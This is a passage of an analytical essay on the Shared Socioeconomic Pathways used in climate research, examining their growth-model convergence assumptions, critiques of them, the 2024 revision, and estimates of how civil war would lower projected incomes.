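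This style has a reasonable defence. O'Neill and colleagues wanted each narrative to be general enough to represent a broad category of futures, and they contrasted such narratives with the richer storylines that planners write to explore a particular decision. A story about one oil company or one ruling party would cover far fewer futures and would date quickly. Conflicts over climate policy itself also belong in the separate shared policy assumptions. But a narrative can include actors and still be general, since "owners of fossil fuel reserves" is as broad a category as "weak institutions" and would fit any of the five pathways.

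Power between countries is easier to put into numbers, because it depends partly on the size of economies and populations, which the SSPs already project. In *A double-edged sword into a plowshare*, Moyer (2024) estimated military spending and national power, meaning a country's material capabilities relative to those of other countries, under the SSPs. The estimates came from International Futures, a University of Denver model that simulates long-term development country by country. Moyer found that a sustainable development pathway could destabilise world politics, because it leads to many transitions in which one country overtakes another, regionally or globally.

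This result is awkward for SSP1, in which poor countries grow faster than rich ones and the ranking of powers is therefore likely to change. The SSP1 narrative still describes increasingly effective and lasting international cooperation, without explaining how the declining powers come to accept their position. Moyer's work suggests that this storyline may be too peaceful for the pathway's growth projections, whereas the governance projections for SSP3 make that pathway look milder than its storyline.

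The study does not show that SSP1 would end in conflict. Comparing capabilities can identify which countries are likely to overtake their rivals, but not how either side would react, and strong international institutions might manage the change. The outcome depends on what governments want, which neither the SSP drivers nor estimates of power include.

### Is political change too hard to project?

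Leininger and colleagues blame the gap on both scenario modelling and political science. Scenario modelling developed around technology and economics, and political scientists found the field hard to enter. They also took little interest in modelling the global future. As a result, nobody built political indicators into the scenarios at the start, although reliable measures of institutions and conflict exist.

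O'Neill and colleagues gave a different reason for leaving institutions and political stability to the narratives, saying that these are "difficult to project quantitatively". They are right about the difficulty. In 1985 hardly anyone expected the Soviet Union to be gone within seven years, and an equation fitted to past averages would not have helped predict it. A numerical pathway would also have to specify which countries decay and when. It would be hard to justify a shared scenario set that projected a coup in a real country, and even harder to get governments to accept it.

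But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because the designers quantified other things that are very hard to project, such as average world income in 2100, which varies about sevenfold across the five pathways. These figures are assumptions chosen to suit each story, not forecasts, and a governance figure could be one too. The designers had no accepted theory of birth rates in low-fertility countries, so they chose rates that suited the pathways. They could likewise have assumed that institutions gradually become less effective in SSP3, without having to predict individual coups.

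Some of the designers now seem to accept much of this. *Climate Futures are Political Futures* (Leininger, Buhaug and colleagues, 2024), a longer preprint of the political scientists' argument, has 22 authors. Three of them, Elmar Kriegler, Detlef van Vuuren and Bas van Ruijven, were among the twelve who wrote the SSP narratives. The preprint calls adding political factors an "immediate concern" and warns that models without them underestimate climate risks. Working out how to add them is harder, because governance and income affect each other. Projecting a decline in institutions without changing the GDP figures would fix one inconsistency and create another.

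## Why do the pathways have poor countries catching up with rich ones?

Governance hardly ever worsens in the SSP projections because it depends on projected incomes, which rarely fall. Those incomes come from growth models in which poor countries grow faster than rich ones, narrowing the gap between them, which economists call convergence. Part of the convergence follows from standard growth theory, and the rest comes from assumptions about schooling, technology and institutions that the modelling teams chose to suit each narrative. Critics think the income projections are far too optimistic about the poorest countries.

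### How a growth model makes poor countries catch up

The three teams that projected GDP, at the OECD, IIASA and PIK, all started from a model named after the economist Robert Solow. Leimbach, Kriegler and colleagues (2017), in *Future growth patterns of world regions*, describe the PIK version, which has the simplest equation for output:

$$Y = A\,K^{\alpha}\,(hL)^{1-\alpha}$$

Y is GDP, K is physical capital such as machines and roads, and L is the number of workers. The factor h adjusts for schooling. Economists call the model "augmented" because the original lacked this factor. In the PIK model, a workforce with an average of 16 years of schooling counts as much as one 4.4 times its size with no schooling. A is total factor productivity, which covers everything else that lets the same people and machines produce more, such as better technology. The exponent α is usually about a third.

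Because α is less than one, capital has diminishing returns. If α is a third, doubling a country's machines without adding workers raises output by only 26%. Doubling them again adds another 26% but takes twice as many new machines. An extra machine is therefore most useful where machines are scarce. If two countries have the same technology and schooling, but one has an eighth of the other's capital per worker, an extra machine adds four times as much output in the country with less capital.

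Capital also wears out. A country that invests a steady share of its income builds up capital quickly at first and then more slowly, until all its investment goes on replacing old machines and equipping new workers. It has then reached its long-run income, and only better technology, more schooling or a higher rate of investment can take it further. On the way there, growth approximately follows this equation:

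$$\text{growth}_{i,t} \approx g + \lambda\,(\ln y^{*}_{i,t} - \ln y_{i,t})$$

Here *i* is a country, *t* a year, y its income per person and y* its long-run income. g is the rate at which technology raises y*, and λ is the share of the remaining gap that closes each year. With λ at 2%, a country at half its long-run income grows 1.4 percentage points faster than g, and one at a tenth grows 4.6 points faster.

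Each country has its own long-run income, y*. A country with little investment, few schools or bad government has a low y*, so it can be very poor and still have almost no catching up to do. Economists therefore call this convergence "conditional". The Solow model does not predict unconditional convergence, in which poor countries on average outgrow rich ones whatever their schools and governments are like. Niger can catch up with Norway only if its y* rises towards Norway's, and a modelling team has to assume that it will.

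### How the three teams differ

Dellink, in *Long-term economic growth and environmental pressure*, an early account of the OECD model, gives each of more than 175 countries its own productivity frontier:

$$A_{i,t} = A_{i,t-1}\left(\frac{A^{*}_{i,t}}{A_{i,t-1}}\right)^{\rho_{i,t}}$$

A* is the frontier, the productivity a country could eventually reach, and ρ is the speed at which it gets there. If a country is at half its frontier and ρ is 2%, its productivity grows by 1.4% a year. The frontier rises over time, and it is higher in countries whose regulations leave more room for competition. Countries that are more open to trade catch up faster. The OECD team chose slow frontier growth, slow catch-up and little trade for SSP3.

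Education is the main driver of income growth in the IIASA model. In *Income Projections for Climate Change Research*, Crespo Cuaresma fitted the model to data from 120 countries for 1970 to 2010 and projected incomes for 144. Educated workers help a country adopt foreign technology, so a country with more graduates catches up faster. The fitted coefficients imply that a country with no graduates closes about 6% of the gap to its own long-run path each year, while a country where 30% of working-age people have some higher education closes about 8.5%.

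The IIASA model, like the equation for governance, has a term for each country's lasting features, which here include geography. In most pathways Crespo Cuaresma made these terms move towards the value for the United States. They reach it in 2130 in SSP5, 2180 in SSP1, and 2250 in SSP2 and SSP4, but never converge in SSP3. This is a strong assumption, because it means that by 2130 in SSP5 a landlocked desert country has no lasting disadvantage compared with the United States.

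Leimbach and colleagues modelled 32 world regions, some of them single countries. Productivity in each region moves towards that of the technological leader, at a rate the team chose for each region and pathway. The leader's productivity grows by 0.7% a year in SSP1, SSP2 and SSP4, 0.35% in SSP3 and 1.05% in SSP5.

The table gives the average yearly growth of income per person from 2010 to 2100 in the IIASA and PIK projections. The two teams grouped countries by income differently, so comparisons between poor and rich countries are safest within one team's figures.

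| Pathway | IIASA, low-income | IIASA, high-income | PIK, low-income | PIK, high-income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1 | 3.2% | 1.4% | 4.1% | 1.0% |
| SSP2 | 2.7% | 1.3% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| SSP3 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| SSP4 | 1.7% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| SSP5 | 3.9% | 1.7% | 4.4% | 1.6% |

In the storylines of SSP1 and SSP5, poor countries catch up quickly with rich ones. Both pathways are supposed to have low challenges to adaptation, which would be hard to achieve if today's poor countries stayed poor. That reason doesn't apply to SSP3 or SSP4, and SSP2 is meant to stay close to historical patterns.

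### Comparing the projections with the past

Buhaug and Vestby (2019), in *On Growth Projections in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways*, compared each country's average growth from 1970 to 2014 with its income in 1970. On average, poor countries grew about as fast as rich ones, not faster as the pathways project, although growth rates varied much more among the poor. Schooling improved considerably in poor countries over the period, so the condition central to the growth models was at least partly met.

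They then did the same for the projections. Three teams each modelled the five pathways, and fourteen of the fifteen sets of figures show strong convergence. Buhaug and Vestby looked most closely at the OECD's version of SSP3, one of the two most pessimistic pathways. In 2013 twelve countries, all in sub-Saharan Africa, had a GDP per person below $1,000: Liberia, Mali, Niger, Togo, Burundi, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea, Madagascar, Malawi, Mozambique and Zimbabwe. Their incomes grew by an average of 0.1% a year between 1970 and 2013, but the OECD projects growth of 3.2% a year from then until 2100.

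Over 87 years, an income of $800 reaches about $12,400 if it grows at 3.2% a year, but only about $870 if it grows at 0.1%. Although this future is meant to be bleak, nearly all developing countries in it do at least as well as Sweden did in the past. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, Zimbabwe and Guinea have the fastest growth in the world.

The comparison with 0.1% is somewhat unfair, though, because Buhaug and Vestby picked the twelve by their income at the end of the period, which selects countries whose growth had failed. China was also very poor in 1970, but its growth kept it out of the group. The plot avoids this problem by ranking countries by their income in 1970. It suggests a milder benchmark, in which poor countries merely keep pace with rich ones. At 2% a year, $800 becomes about $4,500 by 2100, still only a little over a third of the OECD figure.

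The OECD figure is also the highest of the three for poor countries in SSP3. Growth in low-income countries averages 1.6% a year in the PIK version and 1.0% in IIASA's, although those groups are broader than the twelve. Crespo Cuaresma calls the OECD projections the reference set for IAMs, so researchers are most likely to use the most optimistic version.

IIASA's SSP3 is the only one of the fifteen projections without convergence. Buhaug and Vestby attribute this to the assumption that school enrolment rates stay at their 2010 levels. That assumption is probably only part of the explanation, because the OECD and PIK teams also took their schooling figures from IIASA and still projected convergence. In SSP3 Crespo Cuaresma also kept the country terms from converging, and schooling has an unusually large role in the IIASA model. Putting SSP3's schooling into SSP2 lowered the projected incomes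 of poor countries in 2100 by more than half. Buhaug and Vestby think this version of SSP3 comes closest to historical trends and would serve better as a "business as usual" scenario than as a worst case.

### Growth without interruptions

Many poor countries have grown quickly for several years at a time and then lost most of the gains. A country that grows by 3% in seven years out of ten and shrinks by 6% in the other three averages about 0.2% a year over the decade. Buhaug and Vestby call the bad years growth disruptions, which are much more common in poor countries than in rich ones. Common causes are swings in commodity prices, bad fiscal policy, political instability and armed conflict. Later studies have tried to measure the economic cost of armed conflict.

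None of the projections includes such years. Worse, the countries that had the most of them in the past have especially high projected growth in every set except IIASA's SSP3. This is because the catch-up equation treats the income gap as room to grow, even though disruptions are one reason these countries are poor. Buhaug and Vestby quote two economists writing for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), who observed that forecasters rarely average a future with a civil war and one without. They usually assume that no disaster will happen, although some countries have disasters regularly.

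Buhaug and Vestby accept that some disruptions are hard to forecast, but argue that researchers can identify the conditions that make them likely, and could project those conditions. Exporters of raw materials, particularly oil, have had far more years of falling income than other countries. Democracies grow only slightly faster on average than autocracies, but more steadily. Growth in liberal democracies mostly stays between 0 and 8% a year, while closed autocracies have more booms and more deep slumps. War has the clearest association with falling income, and poverty makes civil war more likely, so a country can get stuck in a conflict trap.

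The modellers knew about much of this. Dellink warned that wars and natural disasters can push incomes off course for long periods, sometimes permanently. Leimbach and colleagues tested their projections against patterns from the economic literature, including the finding that incomes have not converged across the world as a whole. SSP1, SSP2 and SSP5 fail that test by design, and the team called its convergence assumptions "quite strong". It had considered more extreme assumptions, such as negative growth rates, but applying them widely would make world income implausibly low, and applying them to a few countries would require "a highly arbitrary process" of choosing which ones.

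This is a fair objection to writing a collapse into one country's projection, but it applies less to Buhaug and Vestby's proposal. They want the GDP teams to make assumptions about general drivers of disruption, such as dependence on raw materials, the quality of government and social cohesion. A team could then lower the average growth of all high-risk countries without deciding which of them will collapse.

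The modellers could also point out that SSP3 and SSP4 remain unequal. When Crespo Cuaresma weighted countries by population, inequality between them rose in both pathways from about 2030. In the OECD's SSP3, the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 under perfect equality, stays roughly constant. The count of fourteen out of fifteen gives each country or region equal weight, but populations grow fastest in poor countries, so average incomes can converge while a rising share of people live in the poorer places. Some critics make the opposite complaint, that the scenarios leave incomes too unequal.

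Even with population weighting, however, the SSP2 projection is hard to reconcile with its narrative, in which some countries do well while others fall short of expectations. Dellink reports that in the OECD version, the Gini coefficient between countries falls from 0.64 to 0.15 by the end of the century, which leaves little room for countries to fall far behind.

### Little effect on emissions, more on adaptation

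Errors about the poorest countries hardly affect projections of global emissions. Most emissions come from large economies, for which the Solow model has a good record. If a model puts Burundi's income in 2050 three times too high, its projection of world emissions barely changes. Buhaug and Vestby therefore accept that the SSPs suit research on mitigation.

This may hold less well towards 2100. Leimbach and colleagues note that by then more than half of the world's population lives in the countries left behind in PIK's SSP3 and SSP4. These people's emissions would depend a good deal on whether their income was $1,000 or $12,000.

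Researchers studying adaptation are often most interested in the poorest countries. They commonly use income as a proxy for the ability to cope, since a richer country can build flood defences and its people can buy food after a bad harvest. Dellink writes that incomes in the poorest countries stay around $10,000 by the end of the century in SSP3 and SSP4, and treats this as a sign of serious difficulty in adapting. That is low compared with the rest of the world in 2100, but more than ten times what the poorest countries have today. In a study of hunger or flooding that uses these figures, much of the vulnerability will disappear over time, regardless of how the climate changes.

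Buhaug and Vestby conclude that such studies probably underestimate both climate damage in poor countries and how much worse SSP3 would be than SSP1. They name published studies of agriculture, food security and armed conflict that may have this problem. They don't rerun any of them, so the size of the error is unknown. The error would depend on how strongly each study ties harm to income.

### Projecting world income from its own past

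A critique from mainstream economics reaches a harsher verdict by a different route. Welch (2024), in *The IPCC Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs)*, calls all five pathways empirically implausible and proposes replacing them with statistical extrapolation. Welch writes global emissions as population times income per person times emissions per dollar of income. For income, Welch uses a random walk with drift:

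$$\ln y_t = \ln y_{t-1} + \mu + \nu_t$$

Here y is average world income per person, which grows each year by the historical average μ plus a random shock ν. Using data from 1981 to 2021, Welch estimates growth of about 2% a year and projects an average income of about $75,000 in 2100, with a 99% interval from $52,000 to $107,000. SSP5 ends far above that interval at $139,000, while SSP3 and SSP4 end below it at $21,000 and $38,000.

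SSP2 falls inside the interval, at $60,000. Welch lists $13,000 for SSP1, which must be a mistake, since it would make the sustainable pathway the poorest of the five. Leimbach and colleagues give $77,000 for SSP1, which is also inside the interval. On income alone, therefore, Welch's method rules out three pathways. The overall verdict on each pathway depends on how it combines income with population and technology.

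The interval is also too narrow because it accounts for yearly shocks but not for uncertainty about the average growth rate, which remains even with four decades of data. Welch concedes that the method probably assumes too much stability. And the SSP designers never claimed that their pathways were likely, since they wanted a wide range.

Welch thinks world income grows too slowly in SSP3, while Buhaug and Vestby think the poorest countries grow too fast in it. Both can be right, because the twelve poorest countries hardly affect the world average. Welch's equation contains only that average, so it can't test whether poor countries will catch up.

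### Has convergence already begun?

The best reply to Buhaug and Vestby is that their period is too long. A flat trend from 1970 to 2014 could combine decades in which poor countries fell behind with later ones in which they caught up. In *Converging to Convergence*, Kremer, Willis and You (2021) found roughly this pattern, with a trend towards unconditional convergence since 1990 and actual convergence since 2000. They attribute it both to faster growth in countries that were catching up and to slower growth at the frontier.

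*The New Era of Unconditional Convergence* (Patel, Subramanian and Sandefur, 2021) dates the change to the mid-1990s and attributes it mainly to faster growth in developing countries. It also finds that growth there had become much less volatile, which is directly relevant to the argument about disruptions. An analysis from the Center for Global Development, a research organisation, finds the same pattern without using regressions. Of the 43 countries the World Bank classed as low-income in 1990, 65% have since grown faster than the average high-income country, as have 82% of the 62 middle-income countries.

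Kremer and colleagues also looked at why the pattern changed. For a single characteristic, such as the quality of government, the relationship is

$$\beta_{\text{unconditional}} = \beta_{\text{conditional}} + \gamma\delta$$

Each β measures how growth varies with initial income, and a negative value means convergence. The conditional β compares countries that are about equally well governed, while the unconditional β ignores differences in governance. γ measures how much faster a better-governed country grows at a given income, and δ measures how much better governed rich countries are. When both are positive, good government gives rich countries an advantage that offsets poor countries' tendency to catch up. Kremer and colleagues found that δ had stayed about the same since 1990, but γ had shrunk substantially for many characteristics, though not for investment, population growth and schooling,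 the basic ingredients of the Solow model. If that lasts, leaving governance out of a growth model matters less than it would have in the 1980s.

A published comment, *Converging to Converge?*, disputes this. It argues that the results come from leaving out country terms like those in the IIASA model, which biases the estimates. This objection is stronger against the explanation than against the basic fact, because we can check whether poor countries have grown faster without knowing why. But the explanation matters for a projection to 2100. If lasting differences between countries still hold some of them back, twenty years of faster growth don't show that those differences will disappear.

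Another comment, *Growing Pains?*, accepts the convergence but points out that inequality within countries rose at the same time. Average income may therefore overstate how well the poorest people can cope with a drought.

This literature makes it much harder to dismiss convergence as ahistorical. But it supports slow convergence, and most of the fourteen projections show fast convergence. Also, if 65% of the countries that were low-income in 1990 grew faster than the rich ones, about fifteen did not, and these are likely to include countries with repeated wars and crises.

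More recent experience in Africa is less encouraging. *Updating the economic drivers in the SSPs*, a draft by Dellink, Atarody and colleagues, reports that volatile resource prices caused a slump in sub-Saharan Africa that the original OECD projections had missed. Buhaug and Vestby's list of common causes included commodity prices.

### The 2024 revision

In early 2024 the SSP teams replaced the population and GDP figures for all five pathways. In *New release of the socioeconomic projections of the SSPs (version 3.0)*, Riahi and van Vuuren announced figures that take account of the pandemic and other recent events while staying consistent with the original narratives. This time only the OECD and IIASA, working with the Vienna University of Economics and Business, projected GDP. PIK researchers helped review the results.

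Convergence weakened in the new IIASA projections. Crespo Cuaresma and Zellmann (2024), in *GDP Projections under the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways*, kept the method but fitted it to 171 countries and data up to 2019. On average, projected incomes are lower than before in all five pathways. Poor countries catch up more slowly because they get less schooling in the new population projections and because productivity gains are smaller. The new IIASA figures are also lower on average than the OECD's earlier ones.

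The OECD team changed less of what the critics object to. In *Updating the economic projections of the SSPs*, Dellink, Chateau and colleagues (2024) updated prices, exchange rates, population and short-term forecasts, and improved the rule for investment, but did not revisit the storylines. According to the earlier draft, they also kept the assumptions about which pathways converge faster or slower, so that the new figures would be comparable with the old.

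Neither team added growth disruptions. The OECD projections include the pandemic and the war in Ukraine through IMF and OECD forecasts that run to 2028. Those shocks lower the starting point for later growth, but the model adds no new ones, so growth after 2028 is smooth. The updated OECD set covers 192 countries. Afghanistan, Syria and Venezuela are among the few it leaves out, and all three have recently had the kind of collapse that the projections lack.

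## How much would civil war lower the projected incomes?

The growth models behind the SSPs leave out war, which Buhaug and Vestby objected to in 2019. Petrova, Olafsdottir and colleagues (2023) later estimated, in *The ‘conflict trap’ reduces economic growth in the shared socioeconomic pathways*, that civil war alone would lower the projected incomes by 25% on average across countries, and by two to three times as much in the countries hit hardest. The average is believable because it is close to what the past frequency of civil wars and the income lost in them would imply. The estimates for single countries are much less certain.

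### From development to peace

An earlier study, *Forecasting Civil Conflict along the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* (Hegre, Buhaug and colleagues, 2016), measured how civil conflict had varied with countries' social and economic conditions between 1960 and 2013. It then forecast the yearly incidence of conflict in each SSP from 2014 to 2100.

Hegre had already helped develop a model of this kind for *Predicting Armed Conflict, 2010–2050* (2013). In the model, a country has no conflict, a minor conflict or a major conflict each year. The chance of moving between these levels depends on factors such as population size, infant mortality, schooling, dependence on oil, ethnic divisions and conditions in neighbouring countries. The researchers use projections of these factors to simulate each country's level of conflict year by year.

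In the 2016 forecasts, the risk of conflict falls furthest in the pathways that invest most in broad development, especially for the least developed countries. Reducing poverty and improving schooling in those countries lowers the risk far more than making rich countries richer. SSP1 is as peaceful as SSP5, so fossil-fuelled growth brings no extra protection against civil war.

The weakness of these forecasts is that they leave out the effect of conflict on development. *Conflict Prediction*, a project page of the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), describes the development factors in such a model as "exogenous", which means that conflict cannot change them. In the model, a country's schools and hospitals can keep improving as projected through twenty years of war. The reasoning is also somewhat circular, because the SSPs project smooth development by leaving out wars, and the forecasts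 then use that development to predict fewer wars.

### How the conflict trap works

In the conflict trap, war makes further war more likely, partly by causing poverty and partly directly. Hegre, Nygård and Ræder (2017), in *Evaluating the scope and intensity of the conflict trap*, list four ways this happens: a conflict tends to continue, to restart, to escalate and to spread. They argue that studies considering only one of these underestimate the trap.

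The economic damage from civil war goes well beyond bombed roads and factories. Governments move money from schools to the army, traders can't transport their goods, and skilled people leave. Even the expectation of violence lowers property values. *The impacts of armed conflict on human development* (Vesco, Baliki and colleagues, 2024) reviews this research and reports estimated losses of 1 to 4% of GDP for each year of conflict.

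According to *Quantifying the economic impact of conflict traps*, an article by the economist Joan Margalef for the United Nations research institute UNU-WIDER, a country in conflict has an 80% chance of still being in conflict a year later. In the first year of peace, the risk of relapse is 25%, and about half of the countries that leave a conflict are back in one within eight years. Each year of conflict lowers growth by 3 percentage points, and recovery is very slow. In 100,000 simulations by Margalef and a colleague, a country that entered a conflict had on average 20% less income per person after 30 years than it would have had in lasting peace. In the worst cases, it had less than half as much.

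The following illustration is much simpler than any of the published models. It keeps the 80% chance that a war continues and the cost of 3 points of growth a year, and it adds a fixed chance *p* that a country at peace enters a war in any given year. Over a long period wars must begin about as often as they end, which gives

$$\text{share of years at war} = \frac{p}{p + 0.2}$$

where 0.2 is the yearly chance that a war ends. If *p* is 2%, the country is at war in about 9% of years. It then loses an average of 0.27 points of growth a year, and after 77 years, the time from 2023 to 2100, its income is about 19% lower than it would have been in permanent peace. If *p* is 5%, the country is at war in 20% of years and ends up about 37% poorer.

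Most of this loss arises because wars often continue from one year to the next. If the risk of war were 2% every year, regardless of what happened the year before, income would end up less than 5% lower.

The next table repeats the calculation for the whole range of costs that Vesco and colleagues report.

| Growth lost in each year of war | Income lost after 77 years, 2% yearly risk of a new war | Income lost after 77 years, 5% yearly risk of a new war |
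|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7% | 14% |
| 2 points | 13% | 27% |
| 3 points | 19% | 37% |
| 4 points | 24% | 46% |

How much a year of war reduces income therefore matters at least as much as whether the risk of war is 2% or 5%. The illustration leaves out the high risk of relapse just after a war and keeps *p* fixed however poor the country becomes. Accounting for either would increase the loss. For example, a country that war has kept poor might move from a 2% risk towards 5%.

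### Simulating conflict and growth together

Petrova and colleagues include that feedback from lost income to further conflict. They set out their method in slides from June 2023, *Projecting economic growth in the shadow of armed conflict*:

1. Estimate simple statistical models of growth and conflict.
2. Simulate each country's future to 2100 twice, once without any conflict and once with the conflicts that the model generates.
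3. Calculate the difference in accumulated income per person between the two runs.
4. Subtract that difference from the OECD's original GDP projections.

The run without conflict gives incomes roughly similar to the OECD's, which is some reassurance that a loss calculated in one model can be subtracted from the results of another. The similarity also means that the correction keeps the OECD's assumptions about convergence and subtracts only the income lost to conflict.

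Civil war lowers projected incomes most in SSP3 and SSP4, where the model generates the most conflict. According to the slides, the average loss across countries is 20 to 30% by the end of the century. The slides also list an accumulated global impact of 29% in SSP1 and SSP5 and 46% in SSP3 and SSP4. This must be a different measure, since 46% is well above the range for the average country, but the slides do not define it.

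*Bias in Economic Models Ignores the Impact of War in Poor Nations* (Hegre, Petrova and colleagues, 2023) lists Afghanistan, Niger, Yemen and the Philippines among the countries projected to lose 50 to 70% of their potential income. It adds that a war in one region can hold back a whole country. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, fighting in the north-east draws government money away from other provinces, which must also take in people who flee.

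A rough calculation supports the average. According to the slides, internal conflict typically affects 15 to 20% of countries in any year and costs them about 2% of income a year. If every country spent 15 to 20% of the next 77 years in conflict and lost 2 points of growth in each of those years, incomes would end up 21 to 27% lower. Wars are concentrated in some countries, which makes the average loss smaller, because even a country at war every year can't lose more than all its income. The feedback from poverty to conflict makes the average loss larger. Still, the 25% result requires only that civil war stay about as common and as costly as it has been.

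Even after the correction, the poorest countries grow much faster than they did in the past. In the OECD's version of SSP3, a country that starts with an income of $800 per person reaches about $12,400 in 2100. Losing 50 to 70% of that would leave it with between $3,700 and $6,200, which is still growth of roughly 2% a year.

Hegre and colleagues point out that in the OECD projection, the Democratic Republic of the Congo is as rich as France by 2100. Even if civil war cut that income by 70%, the top of their range, it would still be almost a third of France's. Civil war can therefore explain only part of the gap between the projections and the historical record. The correction leaves out other disruptions, such as swings in commodity prices.

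### The effect on poverty

*Blessed Are the Peacemakers* (Moyer, 2023) estimates how many people civil conflict keeps in extreme poverty, using the International Futures model and the SSPs. It covers 179 countries and twelve scenarios, and compares a baseline level of conflict with a world in which civil conflict stops everywhere from 2022.

In the baseline, conflict accounts for an additional 148 million people in extreme poverty in 2030, about a fifth of the total. Most of them live in South Asia, followed by Africa. By 2050 the number rises to 165 million, which Moyer puts at almost a third of all extremely poor people, and most of them live in Africa. These shares imply that the total number of extremely poor people falls from about 740 million to about 500 million over the same twenty years, as growth lifts many people out of poverty.

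The range for 2030 is 51 to 186 million. The baseline is near the top, so it could be too high by more than it could be too low.

### Does war cause the slow growth?

Countries at war grow slowly, but a failing economy can also start a war, and a corrupt government can cause both, so the cost of war may look larger than it is. In *The Urgency of Conflict Prevention*, an IMF working paper, Mueller, Rauh and colleagues (2024) note that Paul Collier's much-cited 1999 estimate of 2.2 percentage points of lost growth a year is a correlation. In their own estimates, they compare each country with itself in other years and remove the effects of shocks that hit all countries at once. They concede that reverse causation and missing variables are still valid concerns.

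Estimates for whole economies also call for caution because they exceed the sum of the effects that researchers find in individual households. Vesco and colleagues suggest that different kinds of damage reinforce each other, as when fighting contaminates water and the resulting disease lowers output. That may be right, but the national figures may also include the effects of whatever led to the war.

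Some researchers estimate a war's effect by comparing the affected place with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of places without the war whose combined record matches that of the affected place before the war. The difference between the two after the war begins is the estimated effect. *Ethnic Conflicts, Civil War and Economic Growth* (2025) uses this method for the former Yugoslavia and finds an average income loss of 38%, much of it permanent. *Estimating the Effects of Syrian Civil War* (2022) finds a steep fall in output during the first three years but no discernible long-term effect on income per person.

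The Syrian result is hard to accept at face value, since the same study finds that life expectancy fell by about a year for each year of war. The study compares Syria with a synthetic Syria that is 73% Honduras and 18% Bolivia, with some Belgium and Cambodia, so the result depends on whether that mix developed as a peaceful Syria would have. Two case studies also can't establish an average. In the newest IMF research, summarised in Reuters' *Wars impose deep and prolonged economic costs on countries, IMF research finds* (2026), output falls by roughly 7% over five years on average, and the damage lasts for more than a decade. That loss is compatible with the lower half of the range from 1 to 4% a year.

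Whether war itself causes slow growth matters less for the corrected GDP figures than for Moyer's comparison. Suppose that bad government causes both the wars and the slow growth in some country. A projection that lowers the country's income whenever it forecasts war will still be about right, even though war isn't what slows growth. But Moyer's comparison estimates what would happen if the fighting stopped. If bad government was the real cause, peace alone would lift far fewer than 148 million people out of extreme poverty.

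### Today's wars and later ones

Petrova and colleagues find that countries already in conflict have much heavier burdens of conflict at the end of the century. A conflict trap would produce this pattern, but it makes the results for single countries sensitive to the year the simulation starts. A simulation starting in 2010 would probably have given Syria a far lower risk of war than one starting in 2017.

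The largest losses may be overstated for some countries. If war lowers growth by 3 percentage points a year, a country would have to be at war for about 30% of the time until 2100 to lose half its projected income, and for just over half of the time to lose 70%. If war lowers growth by 2 points, the figures rise to about 45% and 78%. Losses that large are easy to imagine in Afghanistan after its last few decades, but less so in the Philippines, where the insurgencies have mostly affected particular islands. Mueller and colleagues find that losses depend heavily on a conflict's intensity. They associate the most violent stage, which averages 71 deaths per million people, with a 9.2% loss of GDP in a year, against 2.7% for a stage with 6 deaths per million. A model that assumes the same loss of growth whatever the intensity would exaggerate the losses of a large country with a small insurgency.

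Forecasts of this kind have a short track record. Hegre, Nygård and Landsverk (2021) compared the 2013 paper's forecasts with what happened between 2010 and 2018 in *Can We Predict Armed Conflict?*. They judged the forecasts reasonably accurate, and better for major conflicts than for minor ones, but the model missed some important regional shifts. Hegre was an author of both papers, so this is not an independent assessment, and the nine years tested are a small part of the period to 2100.

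Missing regional shifts is a serious limitation of long-term conflict projections. In *Projecting long-term armed conflict risk*, de Bruin, Hoch and colleagues (2021) give the fall of the Berlin Wall and the Arab Spring as examples of events that change the baseline risk of conflict for years and are hard or impossible to include. The effect of each driver of conflict may also change over time, and data are often poorest where conflict is most likely. De Bruin and colleagues still favour long-term projections because, they argue, leaving conflict out amounts to assuming a peaceful future.

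Leininger and colleagues noted that even in the worst pathway, the projected conflict risk stays within the levels of recent decades. The estimated average loss is easier to defend because it doesn't rest on an alarming forecast. But according to the IMF research, the number of active conflicts is now the highest since the Second World War, so a projection based on earlier decades may start from too low a level of risk.

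### Which conflicts the estimates include

Both SSP simulations and Moyer's study concern conflicts within countries. Researchers usually take their definition from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), which counts fighting between a government and another party as an armed conflict if it kills at least 25 people in a calendar year. The IMF's *The Macroeconomics of Conflicts and Recovery* (2026) uses the same threshold. A rebellion that kills 30 people and one that kills 30,000 both qualify, although some studies, including the 2013 forecasts, separate minor conflicts from major ones.

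UCDP also records fighting between armed groups when no government takes part, and deliberate attacks on civilians. Mueller and colleagues include deaths of every type that UCDP records, so their estimates cover some gang violence in Latin America, but not other homicides or riots. A bloodless coup, or a dictatorship that jails its opponents without much killing, would not count as armed conflict, even if it ruined the economy. The SSP simulations also leave out wars between major powers.

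The corrected incomes also leave out the effect of warming on conflict. Petrova and colleagues say their approach could later be applied to the link between drought, farming and conflict risk. A few other projections include climate. De Bruin and colleagues cite one for violence within African countries and another that combines three SSPs with projected changes in climate and water.

Petrova and Hegre (2024) have published the corrected incomes as an SSP extension, so other researchers can use them in place of the standard figures. The extension changes GDP but not the population and education projections, even though war kills people, drives them abroad and closes schools. It also starts from the OECD's 2017 projections, which the SSP teams replaced in early 2024. Subtracting the same percentages from IIASA's SSP3 instead would probably count the effects of some wars twice, because the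 country terms in that model are based on decades that included those wars.

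## Where are pandemics, major wars and institutional collapse?

Civil wars are common enough for researchers to estimate their average cost and subtract it from projected incomes. Pandemics and wars between major powers are much rarer, and a single one could change the course of the whole world. The SSP narratives describe societies that would cope well or badly with such an event, but no SSP includes one in any particular year.

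### Trends and events

The SSPs consist of trends rather than events. A trend continues in roughly the same direction for decades, as ageing does, while an event happens at a particular time and may be over within months, although its effects can last much longer. O'Neill and colleagues explained in 2015 that each pathway starts from present conditions and moves steadily closer to its intended mix of challenges until 2100.

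*Global Discontinuity* (Rothman, Raskin and colleagues, 2023) uses "discontinuity" only for a lasting shift in how society works, as opposed to a disturbance after which the old trend resumes. Dale Rothman and Kasper Kok, two of its seven authors, had also helped write the SSP narratives.

The 2015 paper on the SSP narratives lists as an open question whether to write pathways that change direction. Its example is a world heading into SSP3 until a surprise breakthrough makes emissions much easier to cut, which moves it into SSP4's corner of the grid. Pathways like this could show how fast societies can change, and whether the trends of the next few decades rule out some later futures. A switch for the worse would be at least as useful to study. A country might plan its flood defences for SSP1 and find itself in SSP3 by 2050, with its neighbours no longer sharing river data and its budget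 going to the army.

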